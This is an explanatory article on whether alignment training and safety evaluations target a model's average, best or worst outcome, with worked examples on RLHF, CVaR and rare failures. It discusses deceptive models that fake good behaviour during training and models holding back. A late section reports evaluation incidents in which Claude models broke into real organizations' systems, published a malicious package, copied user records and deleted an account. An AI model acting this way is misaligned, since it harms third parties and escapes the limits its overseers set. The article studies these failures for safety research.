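# Mean, maximum or minimum: which outcome alignment procedures optimize, and which one safety depends on

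## What are the mean, maximum and minimum taken over?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt and, in ordinary use, draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question asked twice can get a good answer and then a bad one. Developers use alignment procedures to shift these probabilities towards answers that people want. Developers and outside researchers use safety evaluations to test how often, or how badly, the model still goes wrong. Each of these methods improves or reports the average, the best or the worst of the model's results. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a developer may improve one without improving the one that the safety of a deployment depends on.

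### The procedures

Researchers call a model a *policy* when they treat it as a set of probabilities over answers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) writes π(y | x) for the probability that the policy π gives the answer y to the prompt x. Developers train a model to predict text, then tune it on examples of good answers. Alignment training starts from the resulting model, called the *reference model*.

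The dominant form of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It needs a *reward*, a number that is higher for better answers. Developers get one from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the dataset PRISM in which two models were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second answer. A reward model is a neural network fitted to many such choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that someone prefers y to another answer y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance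 of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change the predictions, and the scale has no built-in zero below which an answer counts as harmful.

RLHF then adjusts the policy to raise its average reward minus a *KL penalty*, which is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality that people care about, and it can be wrong.

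*Best-of-n* draws n answers from the unchanged policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. If four answers score 1, 3, 7 and 2, the user sees the one that scored 7. Balashankar and colleagues treat a persistent attacker as doing the opposite. The attacker asks n times and keeps the most harmful answer, called the *worst-of-n*, which is the one with the lowest reward.

In red-teaming, a team of people, or another model in the automated version, looks for inputs that make a system misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of risks from general-purpose AI, notes that red teams have an advantage over fixed benchmarks because they can tailor inputs to one system to find its worst behaviour, but warns that a search that finds nothing does not show the risk is low. A typical safety evaluation instead uses a list of harmful requests,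 collects one or more answers to each, and has a judge (usually another model) label each answer harmful or harmless. The result is usually reported as the *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading, because the figure is the share of attackers' goals met, not the share of attacks that work. With k attempts at each request, it becomes ASR@k, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds.

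### Five meanings of "worst case"

For a single prompt, the mean over a model's answers is the expected reward or, if each answer simply counts as harmful or harmless, the *failure probability*. The literal minimum is almost useless for comparing models. A model that samples without any cut-off gives every string of text some positive probability, so the worst possible answer is equally bad for all such models, and they differ only in how likely they are to give it. A "worst answer" therefore has to be defined for a given number of draws or a probability level. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request,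 it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

The mean across prompts depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs, so doubling the share of medical questions can change the mean even if the model stays the same. The minimum depends only on which prompts are in the set, not on how often they occur. A worst case over a benchmark covers the prompts its compilers thought of, while one over all possible strings also covers gibberish that people would only type on purpose. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) separates three quantities that could each be called "the risk over n queries". *Worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability among the n queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one random answer to each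 of the n queries.

An attacker can repeat a prompt or reword it until an attempt succeeds, so the attempts vary over both prompts and answers, and the attacker chooses the prompts. The maximum over these attempts on the attacker's measure of success is the minimum on the defender's measure of safety. The success rate rises with the number of attempts k, which depends on the attacker's patience and budget, so a developer cannot determine k from the model.

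A single reward has to combine the preferences of people who disagree about answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an idealized setting with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z in that order, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons against both Y and Z. Y wins 40% against X and all of them against Z, which averages to 70%, so Y gets the top reward although most people put X first. In this case, averaging avoids giving the top reward to the minority's least favourite answer.

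In an experiment on film reviews in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), most annotators cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. A policy trained on one reward became very positive and ignored brevity. The paper's alternative method learns a separate reward for each group and maximizes the expected reward of the worst-off group. The minimum is taken over the groups' average rewards, and a group can be worst off without anyone ever receiving a dangerous answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead lets the policy depend on the user's group. It measures each group's loss by distortion, the largest possible ratio between the welfare of the best fixed mix of answers and that of the learned mix. On human coffee ratings and synthetic ratings, the method lowered distortion for every group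 evaluated.

Finally, the reward function itself is uncertain. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and scoring each answer by their mean, by the lowest of their scores ("worst-case optimization"), or by the mean minus a multiple of their variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it. If the eight give it 5, the two give it −5, and all ten give a plainer answer 2, the suspect answer has the higher mean (3 against 2) but the lower minimum (−5 against 2). Using the minimum protects against a faulty reward model, but it does little about rare bad answers, because the policy still maximizes the *average* of that minimum over answers and prompts. If all ten models score an answer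 at −5 and the policy gives it once in a thousand draws, that answer lowers the average by only 0.005.

### Quantiles, CVaR and the tilted average

Between the mean and the minimum lie statistics that look at a chosen part of the tail, the rare and extreme end of a distribution. Suppose ten equally likely answers have these rewards:

−10, −2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6

The mean is 2, the minimum −10 and the maximum 6. The *quantile* at level α is the smallest value such that at least a fraction α of outcomes lie at or below it. At α = 20% that is −2. People in finance call this value-at-risk. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst fraction α, here the average of −10 and −2, which is −6. If the worst answer drops from −10 to −100, the 20% quantile stays at −2 but the CVaR falls to −51, because CVaR also depends on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. CVaR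 equals the mean at α = 100% and, in this list, the minimum at α = 10%.

A complication arises when α cuts through an outcome. At 15%, the tail consists of all of the −10 and half of the −2, so CVaR is (10 × (−10) + 5 × (−2))/15, about −7.3. The formula that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* handles this automatically:

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − X, 0)] }

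Here E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average, and η acts as an adjustable threshold for where the tail starts. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the version for losses, where high numbers are bad, so the tail is the upper one and the maximum over η becomes a minimum. The formula remains valid for discrete data, such as harmful-or-harmless labels, for which "the average of everything at or below the quantile" can give a badly wrong value.

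A different route from one extreme to the other is *exponential tilting*, which reweights outcomes by the exponential of their reward. The tilted average is

M(t) = (1/t) log E[exp(tX)]

with the natural logarithm. For the ten rewards above, M is 5.84 at t = 10, 4.78 at t = 1 and 2.11 at t = 0.01. On the negative side it is 1.89 at t = −0.01, −7.70 at t = −1 and −9.77 at t = −10.

To derive the limits, let m be the largest reward and p its probability. For positive t, E[exp(tX)] is at least p·exp(tm), since that is one of its terms, and at most exp(tm). Taking logarithms and dividing by t puts M(t) between m + (log p)/t and m, so M(t) tends to the maximum as t grows. The same argument with negative t gives the minimum. When t is near zero, exp(tX) is roughly 1 + tX, so log E[exp(tX)] is roughly tE[X], and dividing by t leaves the mean. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and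 colleagues, 2021) proves the three limits for losses, where the maximum is the worst case. The pessimistic score that Hahami and colleagues derive for an uncertain reward, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], is this average taken over reward models with t = −1/β. It approaches the ensemble's mean as β becomes very large and its minimum as β goes to zero.

The term (log p)/t also determines how large |t| must be before a rare event noticeably changes the tilted average. If a harmful answer scores −1, a harmless one scores 0, and the failure probability is 0.001, a mild tilt of t = −1 gives a tilted average of −0.0017, which is for practical purposes the same as the mean of −0.001. At t = −6.9, where |t| equals log(1/p), the tilted average is −0.10.

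### Two models with the same average

Model A fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt. Model B fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. B's mean failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as A's.

If each model answers each of 10,000 prompts 100 times, both produce about 1,000 harmful answers in a million. A is equally likely to fail on every prompt, so each prompt has a 1 − 0.999^100 chance, about 9.5%, of producing at least one harmful answer, and about 950 prompts do. B's harmful answers all come from the same 100 prompts, about ten from each, and practically every one of those prompts produces at least one.

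| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | Neither |
| Prompts with a failure in 100 attempts | 9.5% | 1% | B |
| Failure probability on the worst prompt | 0.1% | 10% | A |

Which row matters depends on who is prompting the model. An attacker who knows B's weak prompts has a 65% chance of success in ten tries, compared with 1% against A. An attacker with one fixed goal, chosen without regard to the model, is unlikely to succeed against B, because for 99% of goals no number of repetitions helps. The same attacker will eventually succeed against A with enough tries. If a hundred ordinary users each ask one random question, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% for either model.

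Which model looks better under CVaR can depend on what CVaR is taken over, even with the same formula and level. Suppose harmful answers score −1, harmless ones score 0, and CVaR averages the worst 1%. If we pool all answers to all prompts, harmful answers make up a tenth of that 1% for either model, so both get −0.1. The training objective of Liu and colleagues for risk-averse RLHF instead takes CVaR over the answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Leaving out the KL penalty, A then gets −0.1 on every prompt, while B gets −1 on its bad prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of −0.01, which makes B look ten times better. If we instead average over the answers to each prompt first and then take CVaR over prompts, A gets −0.001 and B gets −0.1, which makes A look a hundred times better.

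Real models show the same separation between an average and its spread. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, with 5 answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. This count is more sensitive than the average to mistakes by the automated judge, which agreed with a human scorer on 80% of a sample of 200 answers. One false alarm among 150 answers is enough to add a prompt to the count, while false alarms and misses partly cancel in the average.

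Chouldechova and colleagues changed the spread directly by running two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as sampling became more random. Many prompts had become less likely to succeed, while others had moved from practically zero to slightly above it, which shifted the pattern from B's towards A's. Even the ranking of two models can depend on the number of samples. In the StrongREJECT experiment of Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests beyond that.

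## When does safety depend on the average and when on the worst case?

When the ranking of two models depends on the number of samples, anyone choosing between them has to decide which number of samples matches the harm they are worried about. That depends mostly on how much damage one bad action can do and how quickly developers can correct the model afterwards. A good average is enough if the damage is small and correction is fast, but not if one action can do lasting harm, because the average can look excellent until that action happens.

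### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that average performance is enough in a *low-stakes* setting, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts his definition. Let ρ be the largest difference any single decision can make to the total value achieved, and k the number of decisions a system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

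We can compare the real system with an aligned one that decides well every time. To do this, we replace the aligned system's decisions with the real system's one by one, counting all the later consequences of each swap. Each swap causes a loss of at most ρ, and the total shortfall, called the *regret*, is the sum of these losses. Developers keep collecting the situations the system meets and retraining it on them. The system may handle a new kind of input badly at first, but it makes only about k decisions before the first correction arrives. For certain learning algorithms, the regret is then provably of order ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions.

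With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is a million, or 0.01 per decision. The loss per decision keeps shrinking, and no single term in the sum is large enough to matter, so a developer can train for average reward and ignore the worst case. But if one decision can wipe out the value of all one million, ρ is 1,000,000 and the bound becomes 100 billion. The bound is still true, but it is useless because it is 100,000 times as much as there is to lose.

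The argument also depends on an accurate reward, feedback that continues after release, a system that cannot interfere with its own retraining, and training that works about as well as the theory predicts. The square-root proofs cover convex losses, which have no poor local optima where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the bound is a plausible guess.

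Continuing feedback is a stronger requirement than it sounds, because a bound on "mistakes" in the mathematical sense limits only the bad decisions that receive a bad score. Christiano makes this point in an older essay, *Handling adversarial errors*. If developers check 1% of decisions at random, the learner makes about 100 bad decisions for each one that gets a bad score, so a guarantee of at most ten mistakes allows about a thousand bad decisions. If developers train a model for a month and then release a fixed copy, the number of bad decisions has no bound, since the copy can repeat the same error forever.

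Christiano illustrates how badly this can go with a system that answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. A checker asks the same question about each half of the range, tests whether the answers are consistent, picks one half at random and repeats until a single number is left for a person to check. A system that is wrong only about whether 1 is prime gets the overall answer wrong every time, yet the person catches it about once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano also considers errors that come at the worst possible time. Selecting models for high scores could keep one that scores well only to survive selection, and that model might change its behaviour once the stakes were high.

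Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Two copies of the model debate whether each action was right, and the developers use the outcomes as the reward for continual retraining. The developers then have to show that the agent errs in at most a fraction ε of cases and that the setting can tolerate that many errors. Since nobody can tell which errors remain, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as it can and that the errors may form a coordinated plan.

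Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and ε is 1%, so about ten actions are bad. The developers have a comfortable margin if sabotaging the research takes a hundred bad actions, but not if it takes five, even though the average error rate is the same. The sketch applies a stricter rule to the paper, which is the one output that leaves the datacentre. People may use it only if it survives all n debates, so it is in effect judged by its worst result. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back during training. They also point to errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, which debates about single claims might miss.

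### When one action is enough

A setting is *high-stakes* if one or a few bad actions can cause unacceptable harm. Retraining fails in such settings because the correction comes after the damage. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions if it were trying to. He adds that a perfect reward would not rule this out, since a system could fake good behavior throughout training and then fail.

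Most learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and they learn by trying more or less everything. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. They maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, a system with a payoff of 0.999 in each round has a 37% chance of surviving. A system with a payoff of 0 in one round and 1 in all the others has the same average payoff but no chance of surviving.

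*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is learnable by ordinary standards, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero over time. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends this to agents that must also earn reward. Its algorithm mostly runs an ordinary learner and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. An agent can therefore still learn when mistakes can be catastrophic, but it has to find out what is dangerous from the mentor instead of by trial and error.

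Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that alignment research in general should work to the high-stakes standard, because mean performance is a poor summary when losses have a long tail. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers that Navaie coded alone, four reported a worst-case or adversarial result. With so few papers, the 95% interval for that proportion is 17% to 69%.

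What should a developer aim for in a high-stakes setting, if not the average? Christiano's proposal is to split the goal in two, as Hubinger (2019) explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. We can be satisfied with a model that always behaves *acceptably* and also earns a high reward on average. For this to be a practical goal, requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes therefore count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing interesting at all. What might count as unacceptable is deceiving the people in charge or resisting correction. In symbols, with x a prompt and y an answer as before, the goal is

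maximize E[r(x, y)], subject to y being acceptable for every x and every draw.

The objective is to maximize average usefulness, under the constraint that the model behaves acceptably even in the worst case. Behavior is either acceptable or not, so of two models that always behave acceptably, the one that is more useful on average is preferable.

Giving unacceptable answers a low reward and then maximizing the average guarantees acceptable behaviour only on average, and only on inputs like those in training, though Hubinger expects any safe system to do something like this. A model could, for instance, behave differently after a certain date. Even if deployment resembles training exactly, a small random chance of unacceptable behaviour can remain. Hubinger asks how likely a model that behaved acceptably in all m training steps is to fail at least once in n steps of deployment. If every failure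 rate was equally plausible beforehand and the steps are independent, the probability is n/(m + n + 1). After 100,000 training steps without a failure, the risk is about 1% over the next 1,000 steps and 91% over the next million. These figures depend on the assumption about prior plausibility, but acceptable behaviour throughout training is clearly weak evidence about a much longer deployment.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

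People who work on alignment often assume that whatever can go wrong will, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes possible reasons for this assumption, only some of which bear on what a developer should optimize.

One reason safety can depend on the worst case is that something is optimizing against you. If ten clever people review the plans of a misaligned AI, the AI will look for a harmful plan that all ten miss. The rarity of such plans doesn't help, because the AI isn't picking at random. This justifies a worst-case objective, since an opponent who can search will probably find the worst option within reach, however rare that option is in ordinary use. For an opponent with a limited budget, that option is the worst-of-n answer.

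Safety depends on a kind of average, the probability of a good outcome, when most of the available options are bad but nobody is choosing the worst. Hubinger and others have argued that training can reach deceptive models by more paths than robustly aligned ones. But training is not aimed at producing a deceptive model, so if half of the models it might produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be half. This situation is easy to confuse with the worst-case one because both arise in the same training run, and Shlegeris admits to having confused them until shortly before writing the essay. Making misaligned models ten times rarer helps a great deal, whereas blocking nine of the ten strategies by which a misaligned model could get through training helps little, since the model can use the tenth.

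The remaining reasons concern how to do research or how to form estimates. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe it, because a method that works under that assumption also works under easier ones. People who think disaster is unlikely may still work on unusually bad scenarios because their effort could change more there. Shlegeris models the odds of success as an S-shaped curve, on which extra progress matters most when the chance of disaster is near 50%. A long list of unlikely failures may also be worth addressing because all of them have to be avoided. A hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one, which justifies working through the list without treating any particular item as certain. And since people generally plan too optimistically, it makes sense to shift estimates towards failure.

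Mary Phuong, another researcher, suggested a simpler division to Shlegeris, between when to believe that things will go badly and when to concentrate on the cases where they do. Someone designing a training method for robustness can reasonably assume a perfect attacker, but deciding whether to release a model for summarizing meeting notes requires knowing whether an attacker exists and what one could gain.

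Shlegeris's list leaves out irreversibility, which is the reason behind the high-stakes case. Irreversibility makes a loss larger without making it more likely, and an expected-utility theorist would say that an average can account for that.

### Doesn't the average already count disasters?

Suppose an ordinary answer is worth 1, and one answer in a million causes a disaster worth −10 million. The average value per answer is about 1 − 10 = −9, so anyone who maximizes the average should refuse to deploy the model. If the developers reduce the failure probability to one in a hundred million, the average rises to about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and deployment is worthwhile. Neither decision requires a worst-case rule. The minimum is −10 million for both versions, so a rule that considers only the minimum ranks them equally, despite the hundredfold difference in failure probability, and ranks both below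 a model that refuses every request.

A worst-case criterion can mislead, as a well-known example from computer science shows. The simplex method for linear programming (finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints) is very fast in practice but extremely slow on a few contrived problems. Tim Roughgarden points out in his lecture notes for the course *CS264* that judging by the worst case ranks simplex below algorithms that perform worse in practice, and he calls worst-case analysis unacceptable for this purpose.

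The objection succeeds against a rule that considers only the worst case. Christiano's acceptability constraint avoids the paralysis, though only partly, because doing nothing satisfies the constraint but scores poorly on average. A model that samples its answers gives every answer some probability, including unacceptable ones, so in practice "always" has to mean "with a failure probability below some limit". Choosing that limit sensibly means weighing the probability of failure against the harm it would cause, as the expected-utility theorist recommends.

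But developers average a reward over a finite sample, not the actual harm as the objection assumes, and both the reward and the sample can leave out the disaster.

A comparison between two answers records which one someone preferred but not how much the difference matters. If a rude reply loses to a good one in 99% of comparisons and a disastrous reply loses in 99.99%, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the rude reply a reward 4.6 points below the good one's and the disastrous reply a reward 9.2 points below. The disastrous reply gets only twice the penalty, even if its harm is millions of times greater. If annotators always prefer the good reply to either bad one, their labels contain no information about which bad reply is worse.

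Developers often compress the scale further, and with good reason. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends bounded rewards after experiments in which a lower ceiling on the reward reduced *reward hacking*, where a policy raises its score without giving better answers. The paper also favours sigmoid-like functions, which compress differences between low scores as well as high ones. The standard sigmoid turns a score of −5 into 0.007 and a score of −50 into practically 0, so a difference of 45 points almost disappears. In the example of the one-in-a-million disaster, a floor of −10 on the reward would change the disaster's contribution to the average from −10 to −0.00001, and the model that nobody should deploy would look nearly perfect. But without a floor, a reward range that reflected real disasters would make ρ enormous, and with it the regret bound.

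Now suppose that the reward is exactly right. An event with a probability of one in a million appears at least once in 100,000 independent training episodes with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

In 90.5% of training runs the disaster never happens, so its penalty, however accurate, has no effect on the policy. When it does happen, it almost always happens only once, which makes it look ten times as common as it is. If the penalty is ten million points, the sample average per answer is usually 0 and occasionally 100, while the true average is 10. These estimates are correct on average over many training runs, but a developer has only one run to estimate from.

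A worst-case constraint is therefore best understood as a substitute for the true average, which nobody can measure. Developers need this constraint less as they get better at provoking rare failures during training or at estimating how likely those failures are, and later sections discuss both.

### One failure in a million, a million times a day

Whether a failure that occurs once in a million queries is rare depends on how often people use the model. With a million queries a day and independent failures, the model fails once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it is 99.9%. For a 99% chance of a year without a failure, the failure probability per query would have to be about one in 36 billion.

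An average of one failure a day is an excellent record if each failure is a rude reply, but intolerable if each could cause a death. Some deployments fall in between because harm requires several failures before anyone can respond. The daily chance of harm is 26% if it takes two failures on the same day, and 0.4% if it takes five. This is a small example of the low-stakes argument. Developers can lower the stakes without changing the model, by limiting what a single action can do or by noticing failures sooner.

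Whether failures are independent matters a great deal. If one underlying flaw caused failures in batches of 100, the average would still be one a day, but most days would show no failures, and about once every hundred days 100 would come at once, before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error to guard against a coordinated group of them.

Aviation regulators do use a numerical limit of this sort, a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie cites the figure only as an analogy, since alignment has no comparable accident statistics, its failure modes are poorly defined and the systems keep changing. But in alignment, as in aviation, stronger evidence is necessary where failures would be more severe and harder to reverse.

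### A few runs out of 141,006

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Their exercises were to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, a single run from January, and revised the explanation. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they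 had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. The fourth incident lay outside that set, and Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the larger collection includes a great many harmless transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, which lower the average without any change in how the models behave.

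Neither rate measures how likely a model is to misbehave when it has the opportunity. To study that, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. Still, the pattern matches Model B in the earlier example, with a tiny average failure rate and a very high one in particular circumstances. An average over evaluation runs would not have revealed it, and Anthropic says its pre-release testing had not included an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

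The harm was real but limited. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 copied user records from a company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's, and deleted an account. The models ran without the safeguards that released versions have. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

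These events fell between low and high stakes. No single run was a catastrophe, but one was enough to do damage that retraining could not undo. The low-stakes argument relies on a short delay between a bad decision and the retraining that corrects it, but here it took months for anyone to notice a problem. Anthropic found the first three incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything either.

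## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback optimize?

RLHF trains for average reward minus the KL penalty, whereas the low-stakes argument assumes that developers train for average reward alone. The strength of the penalty determines which statistic the training targets. A strong penalty keeps the trained model near the reference model's average, while a weak one ideally produces a model that gives almost only the best answers the reference model could have produced.

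### The reference model, tilted by reward

For one prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

E_π is the average over answers drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows when π often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives.

To find the best policy, let Z = E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)], an average over the reference model's answers, and consider

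π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). If we put this expression into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π* is the only best policy, and the value it achieves is

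β log Z = β log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)].

This is the tilted average M(t) from the first section over the reference model's answers, with t = 1/β. It approaches their mean reward as β grows and their maximum reward as β goes to zero.

Suppose one answer has a reward of 10 and a reference probability of 0.01, and all other answers score 0. With β = 1, exp(10) is about 22,026, so Z = 0.99 + 220.3 = 221.3, and the trained model gives the rare answer about 99.6% of the time (220.3/221.3). With β = 10, the multiplier is exp(1) ≈ 2.72, and the answer's probability rises from 1% to about 2.7%. The optimal value is 5.4 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, compared with a mean reward of 0.1 under the reference model.

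A rare answer with reference probability p comes to make up more than half of the draws once its lead in reward over the other answers exceeds β log((1 − p)/p). This threshold is 4.6β for a probability of 1% and 13.8β for one in a million. With β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points is enough for a one-in-a-million answer to make up most of the draws. If the reward model scored that answer highly by mistake, training would amplify the mistake, as best-of-n selection also can.

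The answer has to turn up during training first, though. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) uses the fact that the chance that N draws from the reference model all miss an answer of probability p is (1 − p)^N. For a one-in-a-million answer, that chance is 37% after a million draws. So a maximum over the reference model's answers is in practice a maximum over the answers that turn up during training.

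Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as the result of updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward about each answer. They argue that the penalty explains the success of RLHF better than reward maximization does. Language models trained on reward alone become repetitive and less fluent, while some methods that fit a model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the average-reward objective itself, so a bad reward is not necessarily the cause of the repetition. The KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

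### What happens to a rare bad answer

The same formula shows what RLHF does to the worst answers. Take the disastrous reply from the previous section, which scores 9.2 points below a good one. If its reference probability is 1% and β = 1, its probability after ideal training is about one in a million. With β = 10 it is still 0.4%, and with β = 0.5 it is about one in ten billion. A weak penalty thus moves the model towards the best answers and away from the worst ones, but no answer's probability reaches zero.

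The optimal value, on the other hand, is almost unaffected by how bad the worst reply is. Suppose β = 1, the reference model gives a disastrous reply 1% of the time, and every other reply has a reward of 0. The optimal value is then −0.01 whether the disastrous reply scores −10 or −1,000. The best policy practically never gives that reply, so the −0.01 is just the KL penalty for giving up 1% of the reference model's probability.

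When a grader scores answers as right (1) or wrong (0), *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* gives the success probability of the ideal policy as

pa / (1 + p(a − 1)), with a = exp(1/β),

where p is the reference model's success probability. If "right" means harmless and the reference model is harmless half the time, the failure probability falls to 1% at β = 0.22 and to one in a million at β = 0.072. Each further tenfold cut adds about 2.3 to 1/β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target success rate and working out β from it, since the rate is much easier to interpret.

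Dymetman defines a *filtered model*, which has a failure probability of zero because it removes all wrong answers from the reference model and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. This is a version of the acceptability constraint from the previous section, and the ideal policy approaches it as β goes to zero. But developers cannot use it as the target in the same kind of training. A language model gives every string some probability, including the wrong answers that the filtered model removes, so its KL divergence from the filtered model is infinite. A model that fails once in a billion draws therefore scores the same as one that fails half the time, which is also the problem with the literal minimum.

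Dymetman points out that the divergence is finite in the opposite direction, which averages over the filtered model's answers. If a model differs from the filtered one only in failing with probability ε, this divergence is −log(1 − ε), or about ε when failures are rare. For a failure rate of 1%, the penalty is therefore about 0.01, as in a plain average.

### Three algorithms and three averages

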